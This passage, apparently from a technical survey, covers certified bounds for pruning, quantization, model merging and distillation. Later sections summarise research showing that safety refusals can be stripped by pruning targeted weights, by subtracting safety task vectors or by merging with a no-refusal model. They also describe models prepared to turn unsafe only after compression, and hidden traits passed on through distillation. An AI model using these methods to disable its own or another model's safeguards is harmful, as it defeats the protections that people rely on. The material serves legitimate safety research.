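The method could remove almost nothing from networks trained in the ordinary way. Adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights made more neurons stable, and moderate penalties often improved accuracy. The method removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large digit classifiers that were trained with the penalty and were as accurate as those trained without it.

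The more common approach, magnitude pruning, deletes the smallest weights. It keeps some weights that could be deleted harmlessly, because even a large weight has no effect if its neuron is always inactive. When Serra and colleagues used magnitude pruning to remove as many connections as their own method had, it kept 18% of the connections their method had removed.

The largest networks tested had five hidden layers of 100 neurons or two of 800, and each run had a three-hour limit. A shortcut for larger networks is to treat a neuron as stable if it never changes state on the training data. Only about 1% of these neurons changed state on the test data, but the shortcut doesn't prove that a neuron is stable. The method also doesn't work for the smooth activation functions common in language models.

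Even "exactly the same function" assumes exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) points out that most robustness proofs make this assumption, but real networks compute with limited-precision floating-point numbers. Merging neurons changes the order of the calculations, so the last digits of the output can differ. The bounds below need a small allowance for the same reason.

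### How far one altered layer can move the output

Most pruning and quantization changes the function a network computes. Consider a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, and suppose compression adds a matrix E to the weights of layer k. Let ‖W‖ be the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. We can bound the change in the output in three steps.

1. ReLU never makes a vector longer, so the vector that enters layer k has length at most ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖Wₖ₋₁‖ × ‖x‖.
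2. The change to layer k moves that layer's result by at most ‖E‖ times this length.
3. Each later layer stretches the difference by at most its own norm.

The output therefore moves by at most

B = ‖x‖ × ‖E‖ × (the product of the other layers' norms).

Biases invalidate the first step because they can lengthen the vector. For a particular input, we can instead run the original network and measure the length of the vector that enters layer k, which also gives a tighter bound.

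If compression changes every layer, with a matrix Eᵢ for layer i, the same argument applied to one layer at a time gives a bound of

‖x‖ × [(‖W₁‖ + ‖E₁‖) × … × (‖W_L‖ + ‖E_L‖) − ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖].

A classifier's label stays the same if its score leads the runner-up's by more than √2·B, where B is an upper bound on the length of d, the vector of changes in the scores. The lead of class a over class b changes by d_a − d_b, and (d_a − d_b)² is at most 2(d_a² + d_b²), so the lead shrinks by at most √2·B. We cannot lower this threshold if we know only B, because the top score could fall by B/√2 while the runner-up's rises by the same amount.

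Suppose a network has three layers with norms 2, 1.5 and 2, the input has length 1, and we prune 25 weights of size 0.01 from the middle layer. The norm of the change is at most the square root of the sum of the squared pruned weights, which is √(25 × 0.0001) = 0.05. So B is at most 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2, and every label with a lead above 0.283 stays the same. Scores of 3.1 and 2.7 are far enough apart to guarantee this, but 3.1 and 2.9 are not. If rounding instead changes each of the three layers by a matrix of norm 0.01, the bound is 2.01 × 1.51 × 2.01 − 6, or about 0.10, and the required lead is about 0.14.

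The bound becomes useless in deep networks. With 20 layers of norm 2, a change of norm 0.05 in one layer gives B = 2¹⁹ × 0.05, or about 26,000, so a label needs a lead of about 37,000 to be guaranteed. The calculation assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can, which rarely happens. With the usual random starting weights for a wide ReLU network, each layer's norm is about 2.8, but a layer followed by ReLU leaves the length of a typical vector roughly unchanged. Over 19 layers, the product of the norms overstates the typical stretching by a factor of about 380 million.

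One remedy is a formula that keeps every layer's norm at or below 1, like those in the section on stability. Then B is at most ‖x‖ × ‖E‖ at any depth. The leads are also at most √2·‖x‖, so training has to produce clear decisions within that limit.

We can also start from the top class's lead and calculate how much rounding it allows. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that finds the lowest precision at which the top class stays the same, even if the exact scores change.

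### Proving an error bound for a quantized network

Once the quantized network exists, we can get much tighter bounds by analysing it together with the original. The differential verification methods described earlier can do this when only the weights are rounded. Many devices also round the values that pass between layers, which adds errors at every neuron.

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) handles rounding of both weights and activations. The tool first computes an interval for the difference between the original and rounded networks at each neuron, layer by layer. If the final interval is too wide to prove the required bound, the tool encodes both networks as a mixed-integer program, which can settle the question exactly if the solver has enough time. In one tiny example, rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits gives a maximum error of 0.067, while rounding only the weights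 gives 0.044.

They tested the first stage on digit classifiers, using 30 images and five error bounds for each network. Each image's pixels could vary slightly. The table gives the number of proofs out of 150 for each network.

| Hidden layers | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 100 neurons | 88 | 130 | 136 |
| 2 layers of 100 | 49 | 88 | 108 |
| 3 layers of 100 | 1 | 70 | 86 |
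| 2 layers of 512 | 35 | 102 | 128 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 | 1 | 22 | 27 |

Some of the bounds may be false, so 150 is not always achievable. Depth seems to hurt more than width, since the tool proved more for two layers of 512 neurons than for three layers of 100. Another test included aircraft collision-avoidance networks but left out the largest digit classifier. In that test, the first stage alone proved 60% of the tasks, and the full method settled 89% with a limit of one hour per task.

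### Keeping the original as a fallback

These proofs cover small regions around chosen inputs. Over larger regions, it is usually impossible to prove that the label never changes, because of inputs near the boundaries between classes. Differential verification has the same problem. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) avoids it by detecting such inputs when the network is in use.

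For each class, their program computes an upper limit on the quantized network's lead when it chooses that class and the original network doesn't. If the quantized network's lead on a new input is above this limit, the original must choose the same class. Otherwise, the system tries 12 bits, then 16, and finally runs the original network. Its answer therefore matches the original's on every allowed input, so it preserves every property of the classifications. Unlike Leroy's validator, this system decides for each input whether to fall back.

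The limits serve the same purpose as √2·B, but they come from a mixed-integer program instead of a product of norms. The table gives results for networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. The second column gives the share of test inputs on which the 8-bit network agreed with the original, and the others give the share for which agreement was certain.

| Task | Agreed at 8 bits | Certain at 8 bits | Certain at 12 bits | Certain at 16 bits |
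|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict high income | 98.7% | 64.1% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| Predict credit default | 99.8% | 80.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Recognise digits | 98.7% | 14.0% | 91.0% | 99.4% |

For digits, the 8-bit network almost always gave the same answer as the original, but the limit was enough to prove this for only one image in seven, so starting at 12 bits took less computation. On average across the experiments, the system needed 3.8 times less computation than the original network. It saves no memory, since it stores the original as well as the quantized versions. Computing the limits took up to an hour and a half, even for these small networks.

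Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also propose a version for devices that can't store the original network. It trains several similar networks, quantizes them all, and uses the first one whose lead is above its own limit. I think this guarantee is much weaker than the paper suggests. It shows that the answer matches the unquantized version of whichever network gave it, but that unquantized version may disagree with the original network. A property proved for the original therefore doesn't carry over.

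### Covering many compressed versions at once

The tools so far check particular quantized networks. *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* (Dang, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds how much a network can differ from any version that rounding could produce, given a maximum rounding distance. This is like certifying a box of weights, except that the inputs and the values between layers can vary too. A faster version of the calculation uses interval bound propagation during training, so that the network learns to tolerate rounding. The guarantee covers the inputs in a finite dataset, and the developer can choose the rounding method later.

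*ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gets tighter bounds when the changes are in a single layer. For a fixed input, that layer's result depends linearly on its weights, so the tool can describe all possible results exactly. It then passes this set through the remaining layers and tracks how the values depend on one another, which plain intervals can't do. The tool must still approximate at later ReLU layers. If two layers change, it must also approximate the products of their unknown changes.

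One test of ModelStar used 200 digit images and a network with five hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 neurons. When every weight in the first layer could change by up to 0.03% of the range of that layer's weights, ModelStar proved that the network would still label 189 of the images correctly. An earlier method by Weng and colleagues proved this for 52 images.

Rounding to b bits moves a weight by at most 1/(2(2ᵇ − 1)) of the range, which is 0.024% at 11 bits and 0.2% at 8 bits. The result's tolerance therefore covers any 11-bit rounding of the first layer, but not 8-bit rounding.

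The largest network in the tests was VGG19, an image classifier whose first fully connected layer has about 103 million weights. With a tolerance of 0.01%, enough to cover rounding that layer's weights to 13 bits, ModelStar certified 15 of 20 images and the earlier method certified 8. At a tolerance of 1%, each image took two hours on average.

ModelStar can also give each weight its own interval. An interval from zero to the current value would cover both keeping and deleting that weight, so a single proof could cover every way of pruning the layer. Zubair and colleagues didn't test this, and the intervals for large weights might be too wide for the proof to succeed.

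### Robustness and refusals in practice

Developers usually judge compression by average accuracy, which can hide other damage. Rounding Zhang and colleagues' smallest digit classifier to 4 bits lowered its accuracy only from 96.9% to 96.4%. But across the 90 regions they checked around test images, the 4-bit version was less robust than the 8-bit version, and the gap grew with region size. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen found that rounding an aircraft collision-avoidance network to 8 bits could shift flight paths by more than 13 miles. Serra and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary pruning reduces accuracy mostly on a few classes.

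Using more bits doesn't always help. In the two-weight model from the first section, rounding (0.29, 0.21) to multiples of 0.2 broke specification B, but coarser rounding to multiples of 0.4 gives (0.4, 0.4), which satisfies it. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2019) showed that quantization can make a robust network fragile or a fragile one robust, so the result of verifying the unrounded network may not hold for the quantized one.

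Pruning can weaken a language model's refusals if it removes the wrong weights. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang et al., 2024) identified weights that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for other tasks. Deleting these weights, about 3% of the total, made chat models comply with harmful requests and left most of their other abilities intact. Because the weights were chosen deliberately, the result shows how concentrated refusal behaviour can be but doesn't measure how much damage ordinary pruning does.

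The label-lead argument helps explain why a small change in scores can matter here. Suppose a model opens its response to a harmful request with one of two words, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful answer. If the refusal word's score is 3 higher, the softmax gives the other word a probability of about 5%. If compression reduces the lead to 1, the refusal word is still the most probable, but a model that samples its words starts to comply about 27% of the time. So a proof that the top word stays the same protects refusals only if the model always picks the top word.

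A bound on the scores also limits how much the odds can change under sampling. If the scores move by at most B, the odds of one word against another grow by a factor of at most e^(√2·B), which is about 1.33 when B = 0.2. This bound applies to each word separately, so the factors multiply over a longer answer. Nobody can yet prove a useful value of B for a large language model, because the norm bound grows too quickly with depth and the more precise tools work only on much smaller networks.

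Developers therefore have to test for refusals directly, and they should do so on the compressed model, because someone can prepare a model that looks safe before compression and behaves unsafely afterwards.

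## Merging models by averaging weights

The simplest way to merge two networks with weights θ_A and θ_B is to compute tθ_A + (1 − t)θ_B for some t between 0 and 1. As t varies, the result traces the line segment between θ_A and θ_B. A set is *convex* if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Averaging therefore preserves a property, for every t and every pair of models that have it, exactly when the weights with that property form a convex set. The same condition covers larger merges, because the average of three models is a weighted average of one of them and the mean of the other two.

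### Where averaging is safe

Weights that satisfy a set of linear conditions form a convex set, so averaging two models that satisfy the conditions preserves them. Suppose two models share every layer except the last, as when developers train separate classifiers on top of one frozen language model. For a given input, both last layers receive the same vector h, and the scores Wh are linear in W. So the averaged model gives the correct class the highest score on every input where both original models do.

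Averaging the weights of two models can produce a model that is less accurate than either. For example, suppose a linear model should give a positive score to each of the test inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The weights (1, 1, −3) and (1, −3, 1) each get two of the three right, but their average, (1, −1, −1), gets only one right.

A limit on each layer's spectral norm is also a convex constraint. If every layer of two ReLU networks has a spectral norm of at most 1, every layer of their average does too, so the averaged network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

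Models fine-tuned from the same starting point may stay close enough together that the network's output is nearly linear in the weights between them. If it were exactly linear, the merged model's output on each input would be the average of the two models' outputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use this to justify merging, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, call the earlier work's assumption of infinitely wide networks impractical. For a finite network with smooth activation functions, we can bound the error. If an output's second derivative along the line between the two models' weights is at most M in size and the models are a distance d apart, the output at the midpoint differs from the average of the two outputs by at most Md²/8, so halving the distance cuts the bound to a quarter. With M = 4 and d = 0.2, the bound is 0.02,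 so an output that is at least 0.52 in both models is at least 0.5 in the merged one.

Certified boxes need no such approximation, since a box is convex and the average of two models fine-tuned inside it is therefore also inside it. The same is true of the zonotopes that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow, which are also convex. This works even when the certified property is a minimum accuracy, because a convex region can lie inside a larger safe set that isn't convex.

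### Identical networks with a useless average

Averaging the weights of two networks that meet a specification can produce a network that violates it. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, so it meets the specification "the output at x = 1 is at least 0.5". Its two hidden neurons have incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and −1. Swapping the neurons changes both pairs to −1 and 1, but the network still computes x and meets the specification. Averaging the two networks' weights makes every weight 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input and violates the specification.

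The same construction applies to any network with one hidden layer of n ReLU neurons. Cyclically shifting the neurons gives n networks that compute the same function. Averaging the weights of all n gives a network whose neurons all have the same incoming and outgoing weights, so it behaves like a single neuron, with output that is constant on one side of a boundary and linear on the other. If averaging preserves a property that depends only on the network's function, every network with the property must still have it after this averaging, which rules out most useful specifications.

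Changes other than reordering can also preserve a network's function. The two-layer networks with weights (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4), from the section on stability, compute the same function, but averaging their weights gives a network that computes a different one.

### Lining up the neurons

One remedy is to reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging. If the matrix P reorders a layer's neurons, we replace that layer's weights W₁ and biases b with PW₁ and Pb, and the next layer's weights W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. This leaves the network's function unchanged. In the example, swapping the second network's neurons back makes the two sets of weights equal, so their average computes x again.

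Finding a good order is harder in large networks. A network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings, according to Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*. They propose three ways to search:

- Run both networks on the same data and pair neurons that respond alike. A standard algorithm solves this exactly for each layer.
- Pair neurons with similar weights. Doing this for all layers at once is NP-hard in networks with more than two layers, so the method improves one layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes.
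- Train the ordering to minimise the merged network's loss. This gave the best results but takes far more computation.

Researchers measure success by the *loss barrier*, the largest amount by which the loss at a point on the line exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the two original losses. Two networks are *linearly mode connected* if the barrier is about zero. *Mode Combinability* (2023) credits Frankle and colleagues with first showing this in 2020, for networks trained from the same initial weights. Entezari and colleagues then conjectured that most sufficiently wide networks trained separately by the usual methods are also connected, after a suitable reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues found a zero barrier between two separately trained image networks. They also constructed weights for which no reordering works, so the conjecture can hold only for the networks that training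 tends to find.

Later results are mixed. Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, trained 1,600 small image classifiers and could not reproduce the zero barrier. Reordering neurons is not enough for transformers, because rotating the vectors that pass between their layers can also leave the function unchanged. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, allowed for such changes and found low or zero barriers between separately trained copies of GPT-2. For models that divide work among "expert" subnetworks, *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) matches the experts first and then the neurons within each pair.

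Very wide networks may not need alignment. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged image classifiers 16 or 32 times wider than usual. Without alignment, accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points for one architecture and 2.7 for another, compared with 7.0 and 5.1 with alignment by weights.

Ito and colleagues explain this by showing that each layer of the merged network outputs approximately the average of the two original outputs, scaled down by a factor that grows with depth. With four layers and equal proportions, the final scores are an eighth of the average. Scaling all the scores equally preserves the label, but it can break a specification with a fixed threshold. If both networks output 0.8 and the specification requires at least 0.5, the merged network outputs 0.1.

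### Low loss does not protect a specification

Two networks can both meet a specification and have zero loss barrier between them, yet their average can violate the specification. This is because the barrier depends on the average loss on some data, while a specification usually covers every input in a region. Suppose a network computes x₁ + a·ReLU(bx₂), and its output must never exceed 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The weights (a, b) = (2, 0) and (0, 2) both reduce the function to x₁, which meets the specification. Their average, (1, 1), gives x₁ + x₂, which reaches 2. If x₂ is 0 in all the test data, every network on the line between the two original networks has the same loss, so the barrier is zero.

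Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar gap in real image classifiers. They connected an ordinary network to one trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, using a curve trained to keep the ordinary loss low. The ordinary loss showed no barrier along the curve, but the loss on altered images did, so choosing a path with low ordinary loss did not protect robustness. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) reports that when both networks are robust, alignment removes most of the barrier. It also used curved paths, and trained them on altered images.

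Merging can also make a network less sensitive to changes in its input. In experiments by Franke and colleagues, a proved upper bound on the Lipschitz constant fell with each round of merging, and the merged networks withstood strong attacks better than the originals but were less accurate on unaltered images. Both effects may arise partly because averaged weights cancel each other, pushing the network toward one that always outputs 0, which has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

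### Averaging outputs instead

We can avoid these problems by running both networks and averaging their outputs. If a specification requires the output for each input to lie in a convex set, and both networks meet it, the averaged output meets it too. The two networks can have different sizes or architectures. Averaging outputs also preserves conditions on pairs of inputs, such as monotonicity or a limit on the Lipschitz constant.

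The allowed outputs must form a convex set. If a vehicle must steer around an obstacle, −1 (left) and 1 (right) may both be safe, while their average, 0, causes a collision. Averaging outputs also takes more computation, because two networks have to run for each input.

For models that generate text, the equivalent is to pick one model at random to write the whole answer. The probability of a bad answer is then the average of the models' probabilities, so a cap that every model meets still holds. But one bad model can greatly raise the average. If four models give a bad answer with probability 0.0001 and a fifth always does, the combined probability is about 20%.

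Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a method that limits this damage. With k models, of which at least s are assumed safe, it works as follows:

1. Pick a model at random and let it generate an answer.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer.
3. Accept the answer with probability equal to the mean of the s lowest of these figures divided by the mean of all k.
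4. If no answer is accepted after R attempts, return nothing.

In each attempt, the chance of returning a particular answer is the mean of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, which is at most its mean probability under the s safest models. Summing over all bad answers and all R attempts bounds the risk at R times the average risk of those s models. In the example, where s = 4 and R = 10, the risk is at most 0.001. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the safe models or define a bad answer. However, it returns an answer only if the models give similar probabilities to the same answers, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little.

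### Adding and subtracting task vectors

A *task vector* is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. If θ₀ is the original model and τ₁ and τ₂ are task vectors from two fine-tuned versions of it, developers can combine the skills learned in both by computing θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂, or try to remove a skill by making its coefficient negative. The result is a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned models only if both coefficients are at least 0 and add up to at most 1. Otherwise, the merged model can fall outside a convex safe set even if the original and both fine-tuned models are inside it.

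For example, suppose the original is the two-weight model with w = (0.4, 0.3), whose weights must add up to at least 0.5. Two fine-tuned versions, (0.2, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.1), both just meet the requirement. Their average, (0.3, 0.2), also meets it. Adding both task vectors in full to the original gives (0.2, 0.1), which fails because its weights add up to only 0.3.

Li and colleagues prove conditions under which adding and subtracting task vectors works for a simplified transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task is to sort inputs into two classes and has its own pattern, a unit vector μ. An input belongs to the positive class if it contains μ more often than −μ, and all other tokens are irrelevant. For two tasks, α = μ₁ᵀμ₂ is positive if they are aligned, zero if they are unrelated and negative if they conflict. The merged model is θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂.

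If the network is wide enough and fine-tuning uses large enough batches and enough steps, the theorems give these results, where β is a small positive number:

- The merged model does well on both tasks if α ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 1 − α + β. The bound on task 1's error grows with λβ, so λ can't be too large.
- It keeps task 1 and fails task 2 if α = 0 and λ ≤ 0, or if α < 0 and λ is negative but not too large. If the tasks are only moderately aligned, a small λ of zero or more also works.
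- If the tasks conflict, no λ gives a small error on both.

A third theorem covers a new task whose pattern partly overlaps with the patterns of several unrelated old ones. If γᵢ is the overlap with task i, the merged model does well when the sums of λᵢγᵢ and of λᵢγᵢ² both exceed 1 by a fixed margin and no coefficient λᵢ is too large. The squares γᵢ² add up to at most 1, so at least one coefficient must exceed 1. The condition for doing well on two tasks also requires coefficients that add up to more than 1, so the convexity argument covers neither result.

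Li and colleagues tested the first two theorems on a larger image model that classified digits as odd or even. They coloured the digits so that colour and answer were linked in the same way in both tasks, in opposite ways, or in only one task.

| Relation between tasks | Best λ for keeping both | Accuracy, task 1 and task 2 | Best λ for removing task 2 | Accuracy, task 1 and task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
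| Unrelated | 1.4 | 91.8%, 88.4% | −0.6 | 95.0%, 50.3% |
| Aligned | 0.2 | 95.6%, 92.5% | 0 | 95.2%, 90.5% |
| Conflicting | 0.6 | 79.5%, 62.5% | −1.0 | 94.2%, 5.0% |

The pattern matches the theorems, but in the last row, removal did not make the model forget task 2. Guessing would score 50%, so a model that scores 5% can still tell odd from even and usually gives the opposite answer.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting the task vector of safety training from a model's weights can recover a model without that training.

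### Merged language models

No theorem covers the merging of full-sized language models, so the evidence on whether merged models are safe comes from tests. Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can produce an unsafe model. To address this, they generated safety examples and optimised each merge on them.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, built 120 merged models by combining each of three chat models with each of two task vectors, using four merging methods and five coefficients. One vector came from harmless maths training and the other from a public model whose refusals someone had removed. They measured how often each merged model complied with 400 harmful requests.

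| Chat model | Before merging | With maths vector | With no-refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51% to 65% | 51% to 65% |

The four methods gave almost the same results, so the choice of vector and chat model mattered much more than the choice of method. The apparent improvement from maths comes mostly from errors the automated judges made on requests for copyrighted text. Low compliance with these fixed requests did not predict how well a merged model resisted deliberate attempts to bypass its refusals.

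Ma and colleagues also tried to predict the damage from the weights alone, by measuring how much of a task vector lies in the directions that change when someone removes a model's refusals. The share was 99% for the no-refusal vector in the table and 0.1% for the maths vector. Deleting that part of the no-refusal vector before merging lowered Qwen's compliance from 46% to 18%. But another model, which had lost its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning, also had a share of only 0.1%, and merging it raised compliance from 20% to 47%. A low share therefore does not show that a merge is safe.

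Merging two safety-trained models can also lose an ability that one of them had. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale and another to refuse harmful requests. The first graded 77.0% of requests correctly, and the second refused 88.0% of attacks. Models made by merging the two in equal proportions still refused 81% to 85% of attacks, but graded at most 12.9% of requests correctly, which is worse than guessing.

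The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so they did not cancel. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the problem to the difference in their sizes, since the refusal vector was four to five times as large in every layer. When they trained the refusal model on less data, which shrank its largest weight changes, the models merged by three of the four methods still graded no more than 10.5% correctly. The fourth method's model reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%. Equal averaging also gives each vector a coefficient of only 0.5, while the theorem for unrelated tasks requires adding the second vector to the first with a coefficient slightly above 1. The theorem's network is far simpler, but this suggests that halving the vectors may be part of the problem.

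Several papers use merging to restore safety after fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a chat model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) makes medical and financial models safer by combining each model's task vector with one from safety training. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers with a safe model. On Llama-3.1, the merged model was less harmful than the original chat model and reached 78.5% accuracy in maths. In *BYOL* (2026), versions of Gemma-3 adapted to Chichewa and Māori scored worse on bias and toxicity than the original, and merging brought their scores back close to the original's.

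Merging with a model from before safety training has the opposite effect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended two chat models with their base models, and the blends' scores on a toxic-text safety test fell towards those of the base models. Scores for hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat. The paper argues that any such blend is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", and its measurements are broadly consistent with this. But the claim would hold in general only if the models at least as safe as the base model formed a convex set, and the network that averages to zero shows that a merged model can be worse than both of its parents.

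## Distillation and the privacy of training data

Distillation trains a new network, the *student*, to imitate the outputs of the old one, the *teacher*. A classifier's student usually learns to match the teacher's probability for each class. A language model's student can train on text that the teacher wrote, or on its probabilities for the next word. Since the student may have a different size or architecture, limits on weight changes don't apply, and we have to compare outputs instead.

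### What a close student inherits

Suppose each of the student's outputs is within ε of the teacher's on every allowed input. Then, as with rounding, the student meets each of the teacher's output bounds once that bound is loosened by ε, and it picks the same class wherever the teacher's top score exceeds its second-highest by more than 2ε.

A student can closely match its teacher's outputs and still lose properties that depend on slopes. If the teacher always outputs 0 and the student outputs 0.01 sin(1000x), the two never differ by more than 0.01. But the student's slope reaches 10, which breaks the teacher's Lipschitz bound, and its output both rises and falls, so it is no longer monotonic.

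Training shows only that the outputs are close on a finite set of samples. To extend this to all inputs, let f be the teacher and g the student, with Lipschitz constants L_f and L_g. Suppose they differ by at most ε on every sample, and every allowed input x is within δ of some sample s. Then

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(s)| + |f(s) − g(s)| + |g(s) − g(x)| ≤ ε + (L_f + L_g)δ.

With ε = 0.02, both constants equal to 2 and δ = 0.05, the networks differ by at most 0.22 anywhere. Most of this bound comes from the gaps between samples, so training the student to match the teacher more closely on the samples would barely reduce it.

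Filling the gaps takes too many samples when the network has many inputs, as with the grid of test points in the section on stability. If we measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate, covering the unit cube in d dimensions with δ = 0.05 takes 10^d samples.

Testing on random inputs gives a weaker guarantee, but one that holds in any dimension. Suppose the student is within ε of the teacher on 10,000 fresh inputs drawn from the same distribution as future ones. If the student differed from the teacher by more than ε on over 0.05% of that distribution, it would have less than a 1% chance of passing this test. But the test limits only how often the student fails on typical inputs, and an attacker can search for the inputs where it does.

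### Robust teachers and fragile students

Ordinary distillation protects poorly against attackers who slightly alter an image's pixels. In *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) measured how often students still classified such images correctly. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, students did so 1.5% of the time after ordinary distillation. This rose to 37.5% when training also penalised differences between the student's and teacher's gradients, which describe how the loss responds to each pixel. Distilling from a robust teacher isn't always enough, since *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) found that one such teacher passed on almost no robustness on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

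Shao and colleagues also prove that a student trained with the gradient penalty is at least as robust as its teacher under two ideal conditions. The student's training loss must be zero on every example, and the networks must be linear throughout the region where the teacher is robust. No real student meets the first condition, because part of the loss reaches zero only when the correct class has a probability of exactly 1.

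We could require only that the student match the teacher's probabilities and gradient. This is enough for two classes, because the difference between their scores then has the same value and slope in both networks. With three classes, the student can match both and still choose a different class nearby. Suppose the teacher's scores are always 1, 0 and 0, with the first class correct, and the student's are 1, 10t and −10t, where t is the change in the input. At t = 0 the probabilities match and both gradients are zero, the teacher's because its scores are constant and the student's because the contributions of its two wrong classes cancel. At t = 0.2 the student picks the second class.

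The paper's other bound does not assume ideal conditions. It limits the difference between the two networks' losses on an altered image, using their losses and gradients on the original image and how far each loss deviates from linear near that image. A certificate based on this bound requires a proved limit on that deviation, which means analysing the student itself.

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) uses teachers that withstand attacks in tests but that verifiers can't certify in a reasonable time. The students learn to match their teachers' internal features, and their training loss includes interval bounds that make them easier to verify. Learning from the teachers improved the students' trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The students had much higher certified robustness than their teachers, so they can't have inherited their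 certificates, which came from verifying the students directly.

### Traits that the data does not show

A student can also acquire traits that its training data doesn't appear to contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. In one experiment, a language model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too.

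Their theorem covers a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher did. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the proof. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at the shared starting point. To first order, the teacher's outputs have changed by JΔ. A gradient step of size η on half the squared difference between the outputs then moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

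Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

So the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever inputs the developer uses. If Δ was a small gradient step on some loss, then to first order the student's step can't raise that loss and usually lowers it.

The two-weight model shows the effect. In the first section, training on the input (1, 0) moved the weights from (0.4, 0.3) to (−0.3, 0.3). The resulting model is the teacher. A student starts from the original weights, (0.4, 0.3), and trains only on the teacher's score at (1, 1), which is 0. One step of size 0.5 takes the student to (0.05, −0.05). Its score at (1, 0) falls from 0.4 to 0.05, halfway to the teacher's −0.3, although that input was not in its data. The student also violates specification A at (0, 1), where the teacher's score is 0.3, which is still safe. By contrast, a student starting from (−0.6, 0.3) would move by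 (0.15, 0.15), and its score at (1, 0) would rise.

To first order, a change in the null space of J leaves the outputs the same, so the student can't learn it from them. To test how much a student inherits, Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to match only the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits. Students with convolutional layers inherited almost none of the confusion. A small fully connected student made the same mistake about 41% as often as its teacher.

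The theorem covers only one step, but the alignment can last over many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) gave a digit classifier three extra outputs that were not used in the teacher's training. The student started from the teacher's original weights and learned to match only those three outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The distillation gradient pointed slightly towards better digit classification on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This defence requires the gradient of the unwanted trait, so it works only for traits the developer can already measure.

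### How much depends on a shared start

Early results suggested that subliminal learning needs shared starting weights. In a similar digit experiment, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying et al., 2026) measured an accuracy of 75.2% with a shared start and 9.5% without. But *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke et al., 2026) found that the hidden layers can start from different random weights, or even have a different architecture, if there are enough extra outputs. The output layers still have to match. The layer that produces the student's digit scores isn't trained, so it can only use internal features that resemble the teacher's. This may also explain the 9.5% accuracy, since a completely new start changes the output layers too.

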